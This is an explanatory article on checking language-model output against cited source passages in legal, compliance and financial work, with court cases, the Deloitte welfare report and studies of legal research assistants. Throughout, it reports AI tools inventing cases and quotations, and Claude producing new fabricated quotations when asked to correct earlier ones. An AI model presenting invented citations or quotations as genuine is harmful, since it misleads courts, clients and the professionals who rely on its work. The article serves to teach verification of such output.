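# Checking language model output against source passages in legal, compliance and financial work

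## How side-by-side review works and which errors it looks for

Side-by-side review is a method for checking text written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text according to patterns learned from large collections of writing. The result usually reads well and is often correct, but it can contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Because the wording doesn't reveal these errors, lawyers, compliance staff and financial analysts need some way to check drafts before a court, a regulator or a client relies on them.

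In side-by-side review, a person sees each claim next to a source passage, or snippet, which is an excerpt from the document cited as support, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. The reviewer does not have to search a ninety-page contract for every statement in a summary, but sees only a small part of the contract and can miss errors that only the rest of it would reveal.

### One sentence and one clause

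In an invented example, a company asks a model to summarise a supply contract, and the summary includes the sentence "If the customer pays late, the supplier can end the contract on 30 days' notice." Beside it, the screen shows the clause the model cited: "If the Customer fails to pay an undisputed invoice within 30 days of its due date, the Supplier may terminate this Agreement on 60 days' written notice."

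The reviewer compares the summary with the clause. The supplier can end the contract over late payment, but the 30 days refers to how late the payment must be, and the notice period is 60 days. The clause also covers only undisputed invoices, so the supplier cannot use it against a customer who withholds payment in a dispute over faulty goods. The summary omits this condition. The reviewer rejects the sentence, writes a corrected one and notes the reason.

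The first step toward that decision is for a person or a program to split the text into claims, which are statements that a reviewer can check one at a time. The contract sentence would become two claims, one about the right to leave and one about the notice period, and only the second has the wrong number. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for general readers in which a language model splits the text and rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. The paper's example is a sentence about the side effects of "this treatment", which nobody can check without knowing which treatment. A contract summary has the same problem with "it" and "the other party".

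Splitting a sentence into separate claims can introduce errors. "The supplier can end the contract on 60 days' notice" is false on its own because the supplier has that right only after late payment. A careful reviewer therefore keeps the original sentence in view while checking each claim.

The reviewer then reads the passage and compares it with the claim. *VeriCite* (2025) summarises an older protocol in which human checkers ask whether a statement needs an outside source, whether the text names one, and whether the statement and source agree. After answering these questions, the reviewer can accept, reject or correct the claim, or open the full document if the passage is too short to settle the matter. Opening the full document needs its own button, because reviewers who can only accept or reject will end up guessing when the passage is too short.

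Finally, the reviewer records the claim, the passage, the document version, the verdict, the reason, their name and the date. Without this record, nobody can later show that a person checked the claim, or spot recurring mistakes. A firm can divide these steps among several people and give each a time budget.

### How the passage gets there

Passages reach the reviewer's screen by different routes, and the route determines how far the reviewer can trust them.

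The model may cite its sources as it writes, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls generation-time citation. This works best with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer using their text. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search may fetch the wrong documents and the model may misuse the right ones.

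The model can also draft first, with a second pass that looks for support, which Saxena and colleagues call post-hoc citation. The cited passage may then have played no part in producing the claim. A similarity search returns the text that most resembles the claim, so a false statement about "30 days' notice" will bring up clauses that contain "30 days" and "notice", and some of them will look like support at a glance.

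In the third route, software copies the quoted text instead of the model. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models, first splits each document into sentences. The model then outputs a pointer to one or more of them, and software fills in the text and its location, such as a page number. Willison, who writes a weblog on software, credits Matt Yeung with describing the same idea under the name Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers lead to real places in the documents, but a pointer can lead to a sentence that has nothing to do with the claim, and a claim can have no pointer at all. The feature also cannot cite scans without extractable text, which matters to anyone whose signed contracts exist only as scanned pages.

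When the model types out the passage itself, the quotation isn't evidence for the claim until someone checks it against the original, because the same process produced both. A model that has the notice period wrong can type a clause with the same wrong notice period, so the claim and the quotation agree. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury suit against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, records that the lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers handed in purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

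Quotations need checking even when the model has been told to quote exactly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give that instruction to models answering medical questions, but check every quotation anyway because "an instruction is not a guarantee." Their software accepts a quotation that matches the source character for character, one that differs only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and one with an ellipsis in the middle.

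Stricter matching would reject good quotations. Lawyers often quote a statute by joining its opening words to the one subparagraph that matters and leaving out the subparagraphs in between, and a plain search for the joined text finds nothing. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, therefore has a separate grade for quotations whose fragments each occur word for word in the act. But a check that accepts such quotations would also accept "the Customer fails to pay ... invoice" from the supply contract, even though it omits the word "undisputed".

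Software can also prevent a faulty quotation or repair it. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, try both. To prevent errors, their software restricts the model, while it is quoting, to words that continue a passage in the stored document. To repair them, it looks for the stretch of the document most similar to what the model typed. Similarity is the number of words the two versions share divided by the number of different words in both together, and the threshold is 0.7. A ten-word passage with one wrong word shares nine words out of eleven, or 0.82, so the software swaps in the document's wording. With two wrong words the score is eight out of twelve, or 0.67, and the repair fails. If the model's quotation includes "30 days' written notice" where the document has 60, the repaired quotation shows 60, and the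 reviewer can see the error in the claim.

### Six errors, and whether a short passage reveals them

An **invented source** is a case, report or document that does not exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* in *Mata*. If software copies passages from stored documents, an invented source is easy to detect because there is nothing to copy. If the model typed the passage, the excerpt may be invented too, and only a search in a legal database will settle whether the source exists. A checker who searches only by citation number may find a real decision and miss the error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. The numbers refer to a volume and page in a published series of federal decisions, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

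An **altered quotation** puts words between quotation marks that the source does not contain. Liu and colleagues, who build their list of errors from real court filings, make test examples by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning stays the same, but a lawyer may not present the altered wording to a judge as the court's language. A reviewer can find the change by comparing the quotation word by word with a passage copied from the original, though software does this better than a tired person.

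A **misgrounded citation** points to a real source that does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues give the example of citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police questioning, for the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct authority is *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Side-by-side review works best on these errors, because the mismatch between a passage about police questioning and a claim about marriage is hard to miss.

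Milder errors are easier to overlook. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four groups: a detail that the passage lacks, a recommendation made stronger ("should" turned into "must"), a statement extended to more people, and an association presented as a cause. The first three have obvious counterparts in compliance work, where a model can easily turn a rule for large banks into a rule for all banks. In each case the reviewer can see that the passage does not support the whole claim, but not that the claim is false, because the missing detail may be two pages later. The reviewer should then open the document.

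In financial tables, a short quoted passage can completely hide the fact that a figure comes from the wrong column. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) gives an example from a Bank of America quarterly report. Asked for the net change in derivatives over the nine months to 30 September 2025, the model quotes the right row word for word, but the row holds four figures and the model picks the wrong one. It answers minus 2,874 million, when the correct figure is 3,145 million, one column along. A text match passes the answer because the quotation is genuine and contains the number. A human reader who sees only the row can't catch the error either, because the dates are at the top of the table. Units raise the same problem, as "in millions" usually appears once, above the figures. Nandula suggests that a checker should require the column heading and the statement of units along with the row, and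 a human reviewer should see them too.

An **omission** is information in the source that the claim needed but the model left out. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on simplified legal text, gives the example of an insurance clause whose maximum coverage amount is missing from the plain-language version. A reviewer can catch this if the passage includes the maximum. If the limit is in the next sentence, or in a schedule at the back of the policy, the claim will match the passage even though both are misleading. Even when the passage is complete, omissions are harder to spot than wrong numbers because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Reading the passage before the claim helps somewhat.

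An **outdated source** was once correct but has since been replaced or overruled. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, dated 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that told banks how to manage the risks of the models they rely on. A compliance memo that presents SR 11-7 as current can quote it accurately, and no excerpt from the letter will show that it has been replaced. The reviewer therefore needs the date and status of every source, though sometimes even these are not enough. Magesh and colleagues show an answer on abortion law that cites *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. The answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so checking the status of the cited case would not have caught the error.

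In a **wrong calculation**, the model starts from correct figures but uses the wrong formula or makes an arithmetic mistake. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on US company filings, lists this as a separate error type. Suppose revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million and the model reports growth of 20 percent. It has divided the increase by the new figure instead of the old one, and the right answer is 25 percent. The reviewer can redo the calculation only if the passage includes both revenue figures. Searching the filing for "25 percent" may find nothing, since the company may never have printed it.

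### Scoring a reviewer with ten claims

Suppose a summary contains ten claims, six correct and four wrong. The reviewer rejects three of the wrong ones and, out of caution, one of the correct ones.

The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer rejects, here three out of four, or 75 percent. The false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that the reviewer rejects, here one out of six, or about 17 percent. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of 100 percent on both. Plain accuracy misleads in the opposite direction, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is right nine times out of ten if only one claim in ten is wrong.

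Calculating either rate requires knowing which claims are wrong. Nobody knows this in daily work, so a firm that wants the figures can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

If a reviewer has a 75 percent chance of catching each of the four errors, independently of the others, the chance of catching all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. The summary therefore goes out with at least one error about two times out of three.

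Approving the wrong claim was a case of overreliance, which *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) defines as accepting an incorrect suggestion from a machine. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, as the reviewer did with the sixth good claim. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checking, can cause overreliance, but overreliance looks the same from outside whether or not the bias is present. A reviewer who approves the 30-day notice period because the screen showed only half the clause has relied on a wrong claim without automation bias. A longer passage would help that reviewer, but not one who reads the clause, sees 60, and still approves 30 on the assumption that the model must have found an amendment somewhere. The second reviewer has shown automation bias.

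## Reviewed documents that still contained invented sources

Three American court briefs and an Australian government report contained false citations even though people or programs had reviewed them. The reviewers mostly did not compare the final text with its sources. This is a different failure from reading both a claim and the clause it describes and still approving the wrong notice period.

### Four partners and one invented case

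In January 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $24 million in a suit over two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in an apartment that the Chicago Housing Authority owned. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict and the size of the award in a brief that relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, a case that ChatGPT had made up. In the invented case, the Supreme Court let a defendant point to other sources of contamination. The trial judge had barred that kind of evidence unless an expert backed it up, so such a ruling would have supported the authority's challenge.

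The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how the brief passed through the firm. Danielle Malaty, a partner who had been a lawyer for eleven years, drafted parts of it with ChatGPT and did not read the cases. She sent her work to another partner, Daniel Woods. William O'Connell, co-head of the firm's appellate group, led the team preparing the brief, and Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, signed it. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes a Chicago Tribune report that the housing authority's in-house counsel also reviewed the draft.

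In July Judge Thomas Cushing asked the lawyers how the case had got past review. Malaty said she had expected several layers of review and was not the person signing the brief. Mason had reviewed the brief for typos and trial facts but had not checked its 58 cases. He did not think anyone expected him to, and planned to read them when he prepared for oral argument. As far as either of them knew, nobody at the firm had discussed *Mack* before 20 May, when the families' lawyers said they could not find it.

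Comparing the brief in *Mack* with source passages from a legal database would have caught the invented citation. The citation was also suspicious in itself, because the brief credited the decision to the Supreme Court but cited "Ill. App. 3d", the published series for Illinois's intermediate appeals court.

The families' lawyers then found fourteen places where the brief cited a case for a claim the case does not support. In *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to order a remittitur, which is a court's reduction of a jury award, but the brief cited the case as upholding one. *Johnson v. Mers* never went to trial, though the brief said it had approved a cut in an award for pain and suffering. A badly chosen passage could hide misgrounded citations like these. A court that refuses to cut an award may first explain when courts can cut one, and a search for "excessive"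 and "remittitur" could easily return that explanation. The reviewer needs the part of the opinion that gives the outcome.

The firm blamed AI for only two of its errors, both invented cases, so some of the fourteen may be ordinary human mistakes. Mason's check of the facts also went badly. Cushing found that he had misdescribed the other side's arguments at trial and that the transcripts readily disproved his account. A reviewer would have needed the transcripts as source passages to check that part of the brief.

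Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. Together, these cover the 59.5 hours that the families' lawyer spent on the false citations, at $1,000 an hour. The judge also struck out the client's arguments about other sources of lead and about the size of the award. Malaty paid nothing, because the sanctions rule covers only the person who signs. Cushing was harshest about what happened after the discovery. Mason had 58 days to read the remaining cases, and then told the court three times that *Mack* was the only bad citation.

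The families' own motion for sanctions contained an invented quotation, according to *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, an article by another law firm, HeplerBroom. The families' lawyer had asked ChatGPT for Illinois Supreme Court quotes on candor.

### Counting on the other reviewers

Malaty relied on the partners who would read the brief after her, and Mason relied on those who had worked on it before him. Extra reviewers don't help much when each relies on the others, and they can make things worse.

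If a reviewer who knows nobody else will look catches an invented case half the time, three such reviewers working independently would all miss it only one time in eight (0.5³). But if each of the three expects the other two to do the checking, and therefore catches it only one time in ten, all three would miss it about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Together they would catch it 27 percent of the time, roughly half as often as the single reviewer who felt responsible. These figures are hypothetical, but Mason's own chance of catching *Mack* must have been close to zero, since he left the cases for later.

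Other courts have seen the same habit. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks judges' orders on AI, lists an October 2025 Louisiana case, *Lafontant v. Coolidge-CLK*, in which a lawyer admitted that he had not checked the citations in the final draft. His explanation also involved a law clerk and another lawyer. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Mississippi judge fined four lawyers, from both sides of one case, a total of $8,000. She warned local counsel, who file papers in a court on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere, against being a "rubberstamp".

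A review record would have exposed the gap before filing, because the space for a name beside *Mack* would have been empty. A busy partner can still sign without reading, but the record shows whose job it was to check.

### Three rounds of AI review and no human reader

Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who works alone, defended Affable Avenue, one of several companies that a toy business sued for trademark infringement. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in Feldman's June 2025 brief did not exist. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, counted eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman quoted from them.

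Feldman told the judge that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, then used the cite checker Paxton AI, then ran the brief through AI again. He did not check the citations himself. He said he'd had no time to visit the bar association library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the large commercial databases of case law.

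Feldman blamed the review for the errors, suggesting that the programs had replaced good citations with false ones and that he had taken the changes for corrections. Failla did not believe this and concluded that he had used AI to generate the false citations. Her opinion is therefore poor evidence about how well vLex or Paxton AI works, since nobody established what text the programs received or what warnings they gave. But Feldman had written to MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, so a clean result from them was no evidence that those citations were real.

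Other litigants also filed errors after using several AI tools. Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' articles, describes two Connecticut rulings from August 2026. In one case, a lawyer used three AI tools to draft a filing that contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. In the other, a person without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations.

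Side-by-side review would have exposed the fourteen invented cases and eight false quotations in Feldman's brief. In a later filing, when the judge asked him to explain himself, he quoted a sentence from *Mata v. Avianca* that is not in the decision. The sentence came from an article about the risks of ChatGPT on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Illinois case. The quotation would match that article word for word, so the reviewer also has to see which document a passage comes from.

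Then, in August, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief. He said he had put every case in a spreadsheet and checked that the citations were correct, without reviewing the substance. The brief still cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast* in a discussion of New York's consumer protection statute. The volume and page number lead to a federal criminal appeal. A real case with almost the same name exists, but it concerns credit reporting and never mentions the statute. Feldman had meant a third case, *Himmelstein, McConnell*, which other papers in the suit had cited correctly. Reading the opinion beside the claim would reveal the mismatch, which a search for the name alone could miss.

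Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue because its lawyer, Feldman, had submitted three filings with false citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in uncovering the citations.

### A clerk's check on a draft that then changed

A man sued Lowe's after tripping over a security cable in one of its Louisiana hardware stores. His lawyer, W. Paul Wilkins, had Claude write a brief on which evidence the jury should hear. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct these errors and filed the new version without reading it. *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reprints the judge's account.

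The clerk had checked the draft properly, but Wilkins filed a rewritten version. A review covers only the text the reviewer saw. Once a model has rewritten a draft, every claim needs checking again, including those that passed the first time, because the model may have changed more than it was asked to. If a model is told that a quotation is wrong but doesn't have the text of the decision, it will quite possibly make up another plausible one.

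In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Judge Edwards (2026) listed the errors he found in the filed brief. Every case on the list is real, so checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed any of the errors. But seven quotations were not in the decisions. Two were wrong by a single word, with "policy" in place of "purpose" and "tortfeasor" in place of "defendant". Others matched nothing in the decisions. According to one invented sentence, a plaintiff's decision to have surgery does not count as destroying evidence. That was the point in dispute, because Lowe's complained that the plaintiff had avoided a medical examination before his operation.

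Side-by-side review would have shown all seven, although a person could easily miss the one-word changes. It would also have shown that the brief cited *Tompkins v. Cyr* on the relevance of earlier verdicts, when the cited page is about sanctions.

The error in citing *Collins v. Wayne Corp.* is harder to detect. Wilkins's brief stated that courts "consistently and uniformly" exclude evidence of earlier settlements and verdicts, and then described *Collins*, in brackets after the citation, as excluding evidence that had no bearing on the issues before the jury. Edwards found the description somewhat on track, but the case had nothing to do with earlier settlements. A reviewer who compares the passage only with the words in brackets might accept it. The reviewer has to compare it with the sentence that the citation is meant to support, and even a perfect match with one case would not show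 that courts agree "uniformly".

The review would have missed contrary cases, because a screen of claims and passages contains only the sources the model cited. The brief cited one general case and one rule of evidence on whether the jury could hear that the man's lawyers had sent him to his doctors, while Lowe's cited many decisions going the other way.

Wilkins took responsibility and promised that "a human with a law degree" would make a final check of every citation and quotation. Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, a more lenient penalty than those in the other two court cases.

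### Footnotes completed by AI

The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the price at A$439,000. The 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and an article that do not exist.

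In a letter to the Finance Department, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project. The AI shortened a summary of a Federal Court case, and it completed and formatted the citations using a list of sources and a style guide. Deloitte trained staff to review all AI output against source materials. According to the letter, staff did review the output and corrected some errors but not all. Deloitte did not specify what they compared, and they probably didn't think a task that looked like formatting required consulting the cited works.

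The client also checked the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), a set of released emails, includes a message sent three days before delivery with twelve points about footnotes, links and page numbers. Several links were broken by a stray space, and three pages had missing or misplaced page numbers. This kind of check would miss an invented book cited without a link, such as the one attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford in footnote 2 of the published report.

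Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media to a report "full of fabricated references". Rishniw (2025), the department's deputy secretary, forwarded the first journalist's questions to Deloitte in *Urgent response requested*. The journalist asked about two invented books attributed to Crawford, an article that did not appear to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under a false title. Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of a modular system design, but according to the journalist it argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

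Deloitte also made errors in citing the court case *Amato v. Commonwealth*. It quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

Side-by-side review would have caught the invented books and the *Amato* quotation, because reviewers would have found no passage to compare them with. Reading a page of Carney's article would probably have raised doubts about the design claim. Some other footnotes cite interview records "held on file", which the department's staff could check but the public could not.

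After the errors became public, somebody checked each reference. A spreadsheet among the released papers marks each one as "Accurate" or "Review required", sometimes with the note "Unable to find". The check found errors such as two authors with the wrong first names and a Senate report credited to the wrong committee. But the spreadsheet has no column for the statement each reference is cited for, so "Accurate" means that the source exists and its details are right. A misgrounded citation could therefore be marked "Accurate".

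Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 and complained that nobody had told the department that AI caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Its chief executive then wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter's account of a review that followed policy. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. On 3 February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another version. The only explanation on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page is that this was "to address identified corrections".

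### What a count of 1,870 cases can show

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* contained 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq. The Straits Times had earlier reported 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. Charlotin reported an eightfold increase over the previous twelve months.

The database depends on people noticing rulings and sending them in, so its total is best read as a minimum. The database shows that the problem is common enough to reach courts in dozens of countries. The rulings are also a good source of examples because they often describe in detail how an error got through.

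The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The eightfold rise could come from more use of AI, more careful judges, more contributors, or all of these. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, since the American lead partly reflects how many lawsuits Americans file and how easily the public can read the rulings. The total also includes people who represent themselves, so it isn't a count of careless lawyers. ChatGPT appears often in the database, but a reader can't tell whether it invents more cases than its rivals without knowing how many people use each tool.

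The database also covers only courts, where an opponent has a reason to look up every citation. Compliance memos and analysts' reports rarely have such a reader.

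## Legal research assistants that cite real cases wrongly

ChatGPT can write a citation without looking anything up, which is how a citation to a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, reached a Chicago court. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on databases of real legal documents. LexisNexis promised customers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

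A legal research assistant can link to a real decision that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from a federal court in Virginia. A different judge wrote the opinion, and the case isn't notable, with only one citation outside its own history.

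### How the Stanford researchers graded the answers

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products in spring 2024 and published the final results in 2025. Of the Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without a legal database.

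The researchers registered their questions with an outside body, the Open Science Foundation, on 22 March 2024, when they had tried only one of them on any tool. This meant they could not pick questions afterwards to make the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the court or the date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

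The researchers pasted each question into a chat window and graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. They marked a correct answer accurate if its citations supported it, misgrounded if they did not, and incomplete if it had no citations. Refusals also counted as incomplete. The researchers called both incorrect and misgrounded answers "hallucinations".

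| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI tool and Ask Practical Law AI all gave incorrect or misgrounded answers less often than GPT-4. But the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI had an overall error rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI, mostly because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were incorrect or misgrounded, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

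The rates count answers that contain an error, so they don't mean that a third of Westlaw's statements were false. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. With six claims it is about 22 percent. Some of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI may therefore come from Westlaw's longer answers. A reviewer who checks each claim would find a lower error rate than the one for whole answers, but would have more claims to check in a Westlaw answer.

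Incorrect and misgrounded answers cause different problems. A lawyer who relies on an incorrect answer gives the client bad advice. A misgrounded answer states the law correctly, but a judge who looks up the cited case will find no support for it, as with the true statement about same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda*. The published rates combine the two kinds of error. The study grades citations only when the answer is correct, so it counts a false statement with a misgrounded citation only as incorrect.

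Legal experts sometimes disagreed on how to grade an answer. A fourth expert, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and chose the original category 85 percent of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but it leaves disagreement on about one answer in seven.

### A Westlaw answer beside the decision it cites

One of the Westlaw errors concerned the rule that people who obtain loans by fraud must repay what the bank lost, minus any part of the property that the bank got back.

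| Claim in the Westlaw answer | Passage in the decision |
|---|---|
| When the lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. The Supreme Court established this in *Robers v. U.S.* | The phrase "any part of the property … returned" refers to "the property the banks lost … and not to the collateral." |

The case exists and deals with this question, but the Court decided the opposite. Robers had obtained mortgages by fraud, and the banks took the houses and later sold them. He wanted credit for what the houses were worth on the day the banks took them, but the Court credited him only with the money from the sales.

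A reviewer who sees the right passage can reject the claim in a few seconds. But a search could return the wrong part of the opinion, as with *Barry v. Owens-Corning* in the Chicago brief. If it returned a summary of Robers's losing argument, the reviewer might mistake that for the Court's own view.

Legal research tools have cited real cases that don't support their answers. Westlaw's answer on *Bragg v. Linden Research* credited the court with recognising players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. A reviewer can catch this error by checking whose claim the passage reports. The error with *Byrd v. State* is harder to catch. Lexis+ AI cited the decision for a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land. The decision describes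 that law but also strikes it down, so a reviewer who sees only the description would miss the error.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of the errors, and an answer could have more than one. They found faulty reasoning in 61 percent of Westlaw's bad answers, often when the system had retrieved a relevant document. Side-by-side review works well for these errors because the passage contradicts the claim. Lexis+ AI's most common problem, in 47 percent of its bad answers, was that the search had not found the best sources. The claim may then agree with its passage, and only a reviewer who knows the field will notice that the passage comes from the wrong case.

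Westlaw also repeated points from overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after generating the text and left out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false had no citation to check. A reviewer should treat a missing citation as a warning, even when the sentence sounds like common knowledge.

### Why the rates are history

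The tests ended in May 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during testing. LexisNexis released a second generation of the product soon after its part of the test ended. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study also predates Protégé, the assistant LexisNexis released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's August 2025 release of CoCounsel. Models have improved a lot since the tests, so the current products probably make fewer errors.

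How many fewer is unknown. In *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, describes the Stanford study as a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions. None of the other three studies in the review tests a newer Lexis or Westlaw assistant, and the New York State Bar Association has conceded that independent benchmarks are not available. Specialist products can't be assumed safe in the meantime, and one was involved in *United States v. Farris*, a case about a lawyer's use of AI.

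Even in 2024 the rates did not describe ordinary legal work, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test the companies' claim to have solved the problem. With 202 questions, a rate of 17 percent also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

Some grades are also out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, can bar people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns. The graders marked this wrong because the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders, as the cited article reported. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so a lawyer checking the answer that July would have reached a different verdict from one checking it in April.

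### What law students did with two AI tools

The Stanford study graded the tools' answers before any lawyer had corrected them. A co-author of a later trial argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the comparison that matters is between lawyers who use AI and similar lawyers who don't.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) made nearly this comparison, with students as participants. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal assistant from vLex that uses RAG. o1-preview is an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, but it had no legal database. The tool each student used for a given task was chosen at random.

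Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the students analysed a complaint and wrote an email to a client, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a letter about a ban on working for competitors. All the students were trained on the AI tools beforehand, and the graders did not know who had used them.

According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7. Students reported the minutes they spent, and productivity was the average grade divided by those minutes.

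Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. Productivity here is the grade divided by the time taken, so if a task takes 75 minutes instead of 100 and the grade rises from 4 to 4.5, productivity rises by 50 percent but the student saves only a quarter of the time. LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports the working paper's time savings as 14 to 37 percent with Vincent and 12 to 28 percent with o1-preview.

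The quality gains were new. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial with GPT-4, found that students worked much faster but that the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

LawSites reports three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. If every student finished every task, each tool produced 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations appeared in at most about one in 23 pieces done with o1-preview. The working paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the number for Vincent as roughly the same as for students without AI. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), from Vincent's maker vLex, says Vincent users had fewer than those students. The counts are too small to settle that, though the gap between three and 11 is harder to attribute to chance. Both tools date from 2024,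 so the counts are also out of date.

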